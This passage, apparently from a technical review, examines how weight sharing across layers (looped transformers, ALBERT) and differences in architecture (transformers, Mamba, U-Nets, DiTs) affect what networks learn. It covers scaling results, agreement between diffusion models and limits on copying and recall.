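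When the set of inputs is small, networks' outputs can be compared on every input. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* found large differences between wirings, though little difference between ReLU and sigmoid. It covers all 4,096 ways to connect four neurons and all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits. A wiring counts as able to compute a function only if at least one of ten training attempts gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, so two networks that pass this test for the same function give the same answer on every input.

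Most wirings could learn only a small share of the functions perfectly, and some sparse wirings learned more than denser ones. Short cycles, which are loops of two or three neurons, made the greatest difference. The number of connections alone predicted a wiring's ability poorly, but together with the number of short cycles of each length it predicted most of the variation. These networks receive their input once and then run for three steps, so a loop may help by keeping information available for longer.

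The researchers also tested networks of up to 100 neurons on randomly chosen functions of ten bits, and cycles still helped. Random networks did better than networks with as many connections but no cycles. Wirings designed to spread information widely within three steps, but without three-neuron cycles, also did poorly, so the spread of information alone doesn't explain the result. Adding three-neuron cycles to random networks improved them further, especially when connections were sparse.

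Random wiring produces such cycles by itself when a network is large and dense enough. With $N$ neurons and a probability $p$ for each possible connection, the expected number of three-neuron cycles is

$$\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{3}\,p^3$$

This gives about 0.3 cycles for 20 neurons at a density of 5%, and about 550 for 80 neurons at 15%. At roughly the latter size and density and above, adding more cycles no longer made a significant difference.

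## Using the same weights in many layers

The cycles in these small networks let a signal pass through the same connections more than once. A deep network can do this on a larger scale if its designer replaces the stack of separate blocks with a single block and feeds its output back in as its next input. If $f_\theta$ is a block with weights $\theta$, the two designs are

$$\text{separate: } h_l = f_{\theta_l}(h_{l-1}) \qquad \text{shared: } h_l = f_{\theta}(h_{l-1})$$

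Using the same weights in many layers is called weight sharing across depth, or looping. It is much less drastic than giving every connection in a network the same value, because the weights within the repeated block can all differ.

In a transformer of width $d$, a block's attention has four $d \times d$ matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. The MLP usually widens the vector to $4d$ and narrows it again, which takes another $8d^2$ weights. At width 768, a block therefore has about 12 × 768², or 7.1 million, weights, and 12 separate blocks have 85 million. Using the same weights in all 12 blocks cuts this to 7.1 million but doesn't reduce the computation. Every token still passes through 12 blocks, and each pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so both designs need about 170 million operations per token, not counting the comparisons between positions.

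A network with 12 separate blocks can compute anything the shared network can, because all its blocks could have the same weights. If the shared network learns a task better, the reason must be its inductive bias, meaning the kind of solution that training tends to produce, rather than greater capacity.

### Universal Transformers and ALBERT

*Universal Transformers* (2018) applied this idea to the transformer, using weight sharing as a deliberate inductive bias. The model repeats one block and can learn to stop earlier on some inputs than on others. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), it also adds a signal at each step that encodes the position in the text and the step number, so the shared block can process early and late steps differently. The model outperformed the standard transformer on several language and algorithmic tasks.

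In the next well-known test, sharing weights lowered performance. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, started from BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and shared its weights across 12 layers of width 768. They also tried sharing only the attention weights or only the MLP weights. The table gives the average score on five language tasks and the score on one of them, RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams.

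| Weights that the layers share | Total weights (millions) | Average score | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| Attention | 64 | 81.7 | 67.6 |
| MLP | 38 | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| Both | 12 | 80.1 | 64.0 |

Sharing attention weights did not hurt performance here, and nearly all the decline came from sharing the MLP weights. The MLP holds two-thirds of a block's weights, but its size explains only part of the difference. In a second version with larger word vectors, sharing attention removed 25 million weights and worsened the result by 0.7 points, while sharing the MLP removed 51 million and worsened it by 2.8. Sharing the MLP therefore did about twice as much harm per weight removed.

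A designer can use the weights saved by sharing to make the layers wider. The largest ALBERT model is four times as wide as BERT-large but has 30% fewer weights. Its average score was 88.7, against 85.2 for BERT-large, but it processed training data about three times more slowly. When Lan and colleagues trained both models for about the same time, ALBERT's lead shrank to 1.5 points. Some of the remaining lead may come from ALBERT's new training task, judging whether two passages are in the right order, which raised a smaller model's score by about a point.

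### Looped language models

Interest in sharing weights returned in 2025, mainly because a looped model can do more computation without more weights. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion weights, trained on 800 billion tokens. The model has three parts: a prelude $P$ of two layers that reads the text $x$, a core $R$ of four layers that repeats $r$ times, and a coda $C$ of two layers that predicts the next token.

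$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random. With 32 repetitions, the eight distinct layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Only the core repeats because, in ordinary transformers, the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle ones are similar enough that reordering them does little harm.

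The core receives $e$ again at every step. Newton's method for square roots shows why this is useful. To find the root of $a$, one repeats

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{i-1} + \frac{a}{s_{i-1}}\right)$$

For $a = 2$ and a starting guess of 1, the first three results are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The rule stays the same and repeating it improves the answer, but each step needs $a$ as well as the last guess. Geiping and colleagues also varied the number of repetitions, $r$, at random during training so that users could choose it later. More repetitions improved scores on reasoning tests, up to the amount of computation used by a model with 50 billion weights.

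Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run their whole stack of layers four times. Changing the number of loops after training usually lowers their scores. The smaller model scored 41% on the knowledge test MMLU after one loop, 67% after four and 64% after eight. A version of the larger model trained for step-by-step reasoning scored 76% on olympiad problems with four loops and 39% with eight.

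### Equal weights and equal computation

A looped model can be compared with an unshared one that has the same number of weights, or with one that does the same amount of computation. The first comparison favors looping. Ouro with 1.4 billion weights scored 67.4% on MMLU and 82.4% on the mathematics test MATH500, against 62.5% and 25.8% for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. On most tests it was comparable to the 4-billion-weight Qwen3. But the models were trained on different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of looping. *Parcae* (2026) used the same training data for both kinds of model and reports that its looped model matched standard ones up to twice its size. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that a looped model with 770 million weights did as well as an unshared one with 1.3 billion.

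A looped transformer can use more memory than a standard transformer with the same number of weights, because each loop normally stores its own keys and values for every token. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that on long texts these keys and values can take more memory than the weights, and proposes letting later loops read the ones stored by the first. With five loops, a hybrid model of this kind outperformed a standard transformer of the same size.

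At equal computation, however, looped models do worse than models that don't share weights between layers. Ouro's four loops through 1.4 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 5 billion. Zhu and colleagues trained small looped models and unshared models of the same depth on the same 20 billion tokens, and the unshared models had higher average scores in every configuration. With four loops, the gap fell from 3.9 points for the smallest model in the comparison to 2.5 for the largest.

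Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the cost. They trained 116 models, all with 20 layers' worth of computation per token. Four of the layers were always separate, and the other 16 were either separate or came from 8, 4 or 2 layers run 2, 4 or 8 times. They then worked out how many separate weights, $n$, each model was worth:

$$n = N_{\text{outside}} + N_{\text{loop}}\, r^{\varphi}, \qquad L = E + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

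$N_{\text{outside}}$ is the number of weights outside the loop, $N_{\text{loop}}$ the number inside it, $r$ the number of loops, $L$ the loss on unseen text and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The exponent $\varphi$ would be 1 if running a block again helped as much as adding a new block, and 0 if running it again didn't help at all. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

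When the core's four layers are looped four times, they perform like 4 × 4^0.46, or about 7.6, unshared layers. With the four separate layers included, the whole model performs like one with 11.6 layers, but it has the weights of 8 layers and takes as much compute to run as 20. If the 20-layer model has 1 billion weights, the looped one has about 410 million and performs like an unshared model with 580 million.

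The exponent depends on the training method and on how the loops connect. Adding a second parallel path between loops raised it to 0.65. To save computation, developers often send the training signal back through only the last few loops, as Geiping and colleagues did. In Schwethelm and colleagues' tests, this lowered the loss because the saved computation was used to train on more data. It also lowered the exponent to 0.38, which means each loop became less useful.

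### Reasoning and memorized knowledge

Sharing doesn't affect all abilities equally. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 250 billion tokens and compared each looped model with two unshared models, one with the same number of weights and one that used the same amount of computation. The equal-computation model had 24 layers and about 1 billion weights. They tested the models on factual questions answered from memory (closed book), questions about a supplied passage (open book), arithmetic word problems, and "reasoning primitives", such as finding the value of $d$ given $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$, $d=b$. The table gives accuracy in percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

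| Layers | Perplexity | Closed book | Open book | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 separate | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 separate | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Running four layers six times closed 52% of the performance gap between models with 4 and 24 separate layers on closed-book questions, 77% on word problems and more than 100% on reasoning primitives. The looped model used as much computation as the 24-layer model, but was worse at recalling facts and better at following short chains of assignments.

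The contrast was sharper on artificial tasks that need almost no stored facts. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer got none right, 12 separate layers got all of them, and one layer run 12 times got 99.6%. On symbolic arithmetic problems modeled on school mathematics, eight separate layers and one layer run eight times both scored 73.2%.

The language-model results are less certain. Saunshi and colleagues report one score per design, without showing how much scores vary between random seeds, and some scores appear volatile. In a related experiment, they trained a model with 24 separate layers and added a penalty for differences between the layers. A weak penalty lowered the reasoning-primitives score from 47.5% to 42.5%, and a strong one raised it to 57.2%, although perplexity hardly changed.

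Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds per design, using many of the same tasks but measuring the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. The unshared model was best at factual recall at every training budget. On word problems and reasoning primitives, the differences between designs were no larger than those between seeds. Their models may have been too small to show a reasoning advantage, since Saunshi and colleagues used roughly 70 times as much computation as the largest model in the main experiment. But a larger pair of models, with 20 times that model's budget, also performed about as well as each other on reasoning primitives. The evidence that sharing weights reduces knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning. The contrast between recall and reading a passage is also uncertain, because the intervals around their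 exponents (0.58 for recall and 0.71 for reading) overlap.

Scores by subject also give only loose support. Ouro's accuracy on MMLU rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics when it used four loops instead of one, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning. But accuracy also rose from 44% to 82% in high school geography, which largely tests knowledge, and only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. These figures also compare Ouro with itself using less computation, not with a model that has separate weights in each layer.

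### Why facts need more weights than procedures

Repeating a block gives a model no extra room to store facts. Zhu and colleagues measured this by training small models on made-up biographies, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer. They drew these details at random, so a model could not infer them and had to store about 47.6 bits per person. Models with and without repeated blocks stored about 2 bits per weight. If that rate held for the 12-layer transformer above, it could store about 3.6 million biographies with 85 million separate weights, or about 300,000 with 7.1 million shared ones.

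A looped network needs to store a procedure only once, however often it uses it. To answer the question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", a model must first find the instructor, B, and then B's teacher. In a network without shared weights, an early layer can do the first lookup, but a later layer must do the second and needs its own copy of the facts about B. The early layers need those facts too, because other questions begin with B. A looped network can use the same copy for both lookups. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with three-step questions of this kind, models with more loops needed fewer training examples.

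A test by Zhu and colleagues on nested arithmetic modulo 23 shows that loops can also help training find a better solution. On the hardest expressions, with 24 operations, 12 separate layers reached 34.8% accuracy, two layers run six times reached 78.0%, and three layers run four times reached 92.2%. The 12 separate layers could have represented either looped model's solution, but training did not find one as good. The researchers suggest that sharing weights limits the search to fewer functions, and that these functions suit tasks with repeated steps. Each figure is the best of three seeds, so the typical gaps may be smaller or larger.

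This account also fits ALBERT, which performed worse when its layers shared MLP weights. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that transformers store facts mainly in the MLP. In the paper's own models of about 200 million weights, looping improved performance on mathematics but did little for commonsense questions, where adding banks of extra trained memory narrowed the gap.

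Separate weights may not have to differ much to store the extra knowledge. Under Saunshi and colleagues' strong penalty, corresponding weights in successive four-layer groups had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more, yet the model's closed-book accuracy was 12.5%, slightly higher than the ordinary 24-layer model's. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of that length, which is evidently enough to store many facts.

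### Turning a trained model into a looped one

Sharing weights after training is harder, because the original layers have learned different jobs. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) gives the layers one set of shared weights but lets each depth keep a small correction. For each weight matrix,

$$W_l \approx W + B_l A_l$$

where $W$ is common to all loops and $B_l$ and $A_l$ are thin matrices specific to depth $l$. At width 768, a correction of rank 8 takes 12,288 weights, 2% of a full matrix. As *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) explains, raising the rank moves the model gradually from full sharing back to the original transformer.

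Other conversions keep all the original weights and run some layers more than once, which adds computation instead of saving memory. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) loops through blocks 8 to 11 of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-block model, and runs the other blocks once. Further training on text then adapts the model to varying numbers of loops.

Repetition alone doesn't help. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a version of Qwen3-1.7B that ran all its layers three times predicted text slightly worse after the second and third passes than after the first, even with further training. The remedy was to feed the original word vectors $e$ back in before each new pass, mixed with the previous output $h_{t-1}$:

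$$z_t = w e + (1-w) h_{t-1}$$

The weight $w$ is a single trained number that started at 0.97 in this test and changed little. The later passes then ended with a loss about 0.02 lower than the first, which means about 2% more probability for the right token, using three times the computation. The conversion took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) found that training an add-on with 6 million weights was enough to make a loop work, with the original weights kept fixed. Up to 11 loops, training the add-on worked slightly better than retraining the looped layers.

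### Agreement with unshared models

None of these studies reports how often a looped model and an unshared one give the same answer. The nearest thing is a training penalty that *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes in converted OLMo and Llama models. It grows as the looped model's next-token probabilities $q$ move away from the original's, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

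The penalty encourages agreement, but using it in training is not a measurement of how much agreement results.

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement only between different loops of the same model. On 1,000 pairs of questions, Ouro had to judge whether the two questions meant the same thing. Its answers after the second and fourth loops matched on only 36% of pairs, less than the 50% expected from coin flips. The answers hardly changed after the fourth loop. The third and fourth loops therefore do more than refine an answer the model has already reached, at least on ambiguous questions like these.

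Accuracy alone can show whether sharing weights changed the learned function only in extreme cases. On the sums of 32 numbers, the looped layer and the 12 separate layers can disagree on at most about 0.4% of cases, so sharing preserved the function almost completely, at least on sums of that kind. But on the symbolic arithmetic problems, two models that each score 73.2% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 54% of cases.

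Sharing weights across layers changes the function that a language model learns. At Schwethelm and colleagues' largest main budget, the loss was 2.311 without loops, 2.340 with two, 2.362 with four and 2.403 with eight, while reruns with other seeds typically varied by only 0.001 to 0.003. Differences this large mean that the models assign different probabilities to text, and the factual recall results identify one kind of text where they do. No one has measured whether the models also reason differently when their reasoning scores match.

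## Training different architectures on the same data

A looped transformer has the same kinds of parts as an ordinary one. A bolder claim is that networks with different parts also learn the same function if they train on the same data. James Betker made the strongest version of this claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI.

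According to Betker, nearly every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point" when trained on the same dataset. A model's behavior would then depend on its dataset and "nothing else", while architecture, training settings and optimizer would affect only how efficiently it reaches that point. As examples, Betker says that large convolutional diffusion models produce the same images as generators based on vision transformers, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models. Betker's post contains no measurements.

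The claim can't literally hold for every architecture. A language model made only of MLPs, with nothing to move information between positions, would process each token separately. It would predict the same next word after "bank" in a text about rivers as in a text about money, however much data it trained on. The claim is plausible only for architectures that can all use the information the task requires.

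### Loss on one dataset and loss on another

The broadest test on language models compares transformers with Mamba, a state-space model that, like a recurrent network, keeps a state of fixed size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained Llama transformers and Mamba models of about 420 million weights on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and a version of the Pile (text from many sources) without copyrighted material. They added published models and analyzed over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

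For every checkpoint they measured the loss on one dataset, $L_x$, and on another, $L_y$. The second could be a multiple-choice test, in which case they used the loss on the correct answer. The checkpoints of one kind of model fell along a curve,

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses a model could reach with that training data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Then they changed one part of the setup at a time, trained again, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. New training data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama with Mamba hardly shifted it, and neither did changes in model size, in the length of text the model sees at once, or in most optimizer settings. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, had a minor effect.

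The table compares models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The first two loss columns are for ordinary text. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and ARC-Easy tests school science.

| Training data | Model | FineWeb-Edu text | Pile text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
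| Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Training Mamba on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu raised its loss on MMLU from 2.14 to 5.04, while replacing Mamba with Llama changed that loss by 0.29 at most. Architecture had a larger effect on ARC-Easy, where Mamba's loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu. That is more than half the difference in loss between the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the Pile. Mamba's loss was also lower in a smaller pair of models, by 0.36, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

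Matching curves are much weaker evidence than matching outputs, because loss, like accuracy, is an average that can hide disagreements. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions, and another assigns 0.2 and 0.8, both have an average loss of 0.92, but they give different answers to both questions. The curves also compare models at equal training loss, even if one architecture needs far more computation than another to reach it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the architectures may learn similar representations, but leave open whether the models behave alike.

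They also mention that gradually deepening a model during training, by copying layers from a smaller version, does change the relation between the two losses. The looped models of Saunshi and colleagues may be another exception, since some had higher perplexity than a model without shared layers but still scored higher on word problems.

### Diffusion models started from the same noise

Betker's first example can be checked output by output. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a denoiser $D$ receives an image $x$ with random noise $z$ of strength $\sigma$ added, and the training procedure minimizes the squared error

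$$\lVert D(x + \sigma z,\, \sigma) - x \rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and lowers $\sigma$ in small steps, moving toward the denoiser's current guess:

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x, \sigma)}{\sigma}$$

If the procedure adds no randomness after the starting noise, a trained model always turns the same noise into the same image. Researchers can therefore give two models identical noise and compare the images they produce.

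*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. Most were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. Two were transformers, DiT and U-ViT. The models also differed in training method and in how they removed the noise. To compare a pair of models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 noise inputs and counted how often the two resulting images scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copied pictures.

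Even the least similar pair among seven models, one of which was a transformer, passed this threshold for 70% of inputs. Every pair in a larger comparison scored above 60%, and models with similar architectures scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on images generated by another model of the same design, and the two models matched on 80% of inputs. This suggests that architecture accounts for only part of the mismatch between a U-Net and a transformer, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed, because the training images changed too.

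Diffusion models can agree this closely because their training task has a single best solution. For any noisy image, the guess with the lowest expected error is the average of all the clean images it could have come from, weighted by how probable each one is. Two models that both come close to this average will therefore produce similar outputs. Other image generators can have many equally good solutions. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image, and rotating the space of these lists can give a network that produces the same collection of images but pairs each list with a different image. Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between separately trained GANs.

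This test doesn't work for Betker's second example. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, draw each piece at random given the earlier ones. They share no single starting noise with a diffusion model, so we can't pair their images with the diffusion model's, though the two kinds of model could still produce similar collections of images.

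### How much data the agreement needs

Two models trained on the same images can also agree because both copy them. To rule this out, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping subsets of a face collection (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). With up to 100 images each, the networks reproduced their own training images, so they generated different faces from the same noise. With 1,000, the generated faces resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the same noise led both networks to nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine between the two images' lists of pixel values.

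Wang and colleagues also varied the architecture, training U-Nets and DiTs on separate halves of several image collections, with 300 to 30,000 images in each half. Models trained on up to 1,000 images largely copied them. With 3,000 or more, the images they generated were no closer to their own half than to the other. At 30,000 faces per half, models given the same noise generated similar faces across both halves and both architectures. The number of images needed depended on network size and image resolution.

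Much of this agreement has a simple source. Wang and colleagues compared the networks with a linear denoiser, which uses only the mean $\mu$ of the training images and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how pixel values vary together. For starting noise $x_T$ of strength $\sigma_T$, it produces

$$x_0 = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\left(\Sigma + \sigma_T^2 I\right)^{-1/2}(x_T - \mu)$$

Suppose images vary with a standard deviation of 4 along some direction, such as from dark to light backgrounds, and the starting noise has a standard deviation of 80. A linear denoiser then turns noise one standard deviation (80 units) above the mean in this direction into an image about one standard deviation (4 units) above it. The two halves of a large collection have almost the same mean and covariance, so linear denoisers trained on each half produce almost identical images from the same noise, and these images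 resemble those from the U-Nets and DiTs.

When Wang and colleagues split the images so that the halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. So some of the agreement between architectures is about broad features such as layout and brightness, which even a linear model learns. The deep networks also differed between halves far more than the linear theory predicts. A pixel-based measure can miss such differences when they are in fine details, which contribute little to the total.

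### What the architecture supplies when images are few

For a finite training set, the best denoiser is easy to write down. With training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it returns the weighted average

$$D(x, \sigma) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the training images are just the numbers −1 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$, a noisy value of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.27 on −1 and 0.73 on 1, so the denoiser's output is 0.46. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the weight on 1 is above 0.9999. As the noise shrinks, the output approaches a single training image, so a network that learned this function perfectly could only reproduce its training images. A diffusion model can produce new images only because it fails to reach the best solution for its training set, and its architecture helps determine how it fails.

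A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, and each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It computes the weights $w_i$ separately for each patch, so one part of the picture can match one training image while a distant part matches another. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. If each of ten regions could come independently from any of 1,000 images, there would be $10^{30}$ combinations, but neighboring regions must agree where they overlap.

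The theory needs only the training images and a patch size for each noise level, which the researchers calibrated, not a trained network. It predicted the individual images that trained convolutional networks produced from given noise, with a median $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best architecture on each of four image collections. On small images of faces, a convolutional ResNet matched the version of the theory that can place a training patch anywhere, while a convolutional U-Net matched the version that keeps each patch in its original position. The median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.77 for U-Nets with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture. These layers seemed to assemble the patches into coherent objects.

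Even small changes to an architecture can matter when data are scarce. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and gave them the same noise.

| Version of the U-Net | Images it generated |
|---|---|
| Three stages of shrinking (the standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four stages | Mostly copies of training images |
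| Two stages | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges of the image joined in a loop | Faces with features in the wrong places |

Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its inductive bias fits the images it has to produce. Their experiment is consistent with the near-identical faces at 100,000 images, because the architecture has much more influence when there are only 1,000 training images. But they also prove that some differences would remain with any amount of data. A linear denoiser, however many layers it has, always generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. It therefore generates the same images for any two datasets that share these, even if the datasets differ otherwise.

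The advantage of one architecture over another also shrinks as the amount of data grows. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a U-Net with a DiT that used the same amount of computation. They measured the gap between how well each network removed noise from its training images and from new ones. With 100,000 training images, both networks had small gaps and nearly identical denoising quality. With 1,000 or 10,000, the DiT's gap was clearly smaller than the U-Net's.

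Nothing in a DiT's design favors nearby pixels, but its attention became more local as the number of training images rose. An and colleagues therefore restricted attention in the first six of twelve layers, letting each position attend only to a window around it, from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 positions. The gap shrank on all six image collections they tried. The quality of generated images improved with 10,000 training images but stayed the same or fell slightly with 100,000. Local attention thus built in a bias that the network would otherwise have needed more data to learn.

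The U-Net and the DiT denoised images similarly well but responded differently to small changes in their input. An and colleagues computed each network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. When the networks were trained on 100,000 images, the U-Net's Jacobian had smooth wave patterns that followed the shapes in the picture, while the DiT's had sparse, irregular patterns.

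This may explain a result of Zhang and colleagues. When they used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of a picture, different U-Nets still produced similar outputs, as did different transformers, but the similarity between the two types fell markedly. They suggest two possible causes. The method uses the network's derivatives as well as its output, and it gives the network inputs unlike those in training.

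### Errors of convolutional networks and vision transformers

Error consistency measures how much image classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found high consistency between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, and among convolutional networks in general. These included CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system, whose errors were much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

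Vision transformers depart further from these designs. They cut a picture into patches, treat the patches like tokens of text, and use attention to connect any two patches from the first layer on. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) compared several vision transformers with a ResNet, all pretrained on the same two collections of labeled photographs. On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the transformers' errors were more consistent with people's than the ResNet's were.

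The two types of network must therefore make somewhat different errors, because if they were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, they would be equally consistent with people. The comparison doesn't show how large the difference is, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture probably exaggerate it, since the training photographs don't determine which cue to follow. The adversarial attacks of Hwang and colleagues also suggested that the basic type of network makes an important difference.

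### Copying and recalling text

Among language models, architecture matters most clearly when a task requires exact recall of earlier text. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Mamba and other recurrent models must fit everything they will need later into a state of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved what this costs. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, and the model has to repeat a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of size $A$, then

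$$\text{error rate} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{A^{L}}$$

If two strings leave a model in the same state, it must produce the same output for both, so it can copy at most one of them correctly. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits of information. A model with a 1,400-bit state would fail to copy more than 99.9% of such strings, no matter how much data it had trained on.

By contrast, a small two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and repeating the token that came next. This works as long as no sequence of that length occurs twice in the string. Jelassi and colleagues found signs of the same method in a trained transformer, whose accuracy began to fall when the strings contained repeated sequences of five or more tokens.

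A real model's state is often large enough to hold the text it has to copy. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also tested what models learn in practice. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights from scratch to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models.

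In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly and then received longer ones. As the strings grew, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once. The transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they represented position. The transformer with Hard-ALiBi, a method that restricts some attention heads to the most recent tokens, stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

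The order of the information matters too. When models read a string and then had to find what followed a given sequence in it, the transformers generalized to longer strings and the recurrent models did poorly. When the sequence came first, Mamba could ignore everything that didn't match, so it generalized perfectly and did better than some of the transformers. Jelassi and colleagues also cite a task that requires keeping track of one small piece of information over a long text. Transformers fail at this task on unfamiliar inputs, while the LSTM, an older recurrent design, succeeds easily.

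The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Both had trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity. The researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more names, the smallest Pythia model did better than the largest Mamba model. The 2.8-billion-weight models answered questions about short passages about equally well, but Mamba got worse as the passages grew longer, while Pythia hardly changed.

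This result contradicts the idea that the dataset alone determines behavior, at least for models of this size and amount of training. It is compatible with the near-identical loss curves of Llama and Mamba because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on exactly recalling something many lines earlier, so poor recall adds little to the average loss.

Jelassi and colleagues propose hybrid models, which add some form of attention to a recurrent design. Their proof doesn't apply to a hybrid whose attention layers keep a key and a value for every token, but such a model's memory grows with the text, as a transformer's does. The hybrid also may not learn to use that memory as well as a full transformer does. Greater capacity alone doesn't guarantee recall, since the largest Mamba models failed to copy some texts that would have fit in their state.

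## Removing and reordering the layers of a trained network

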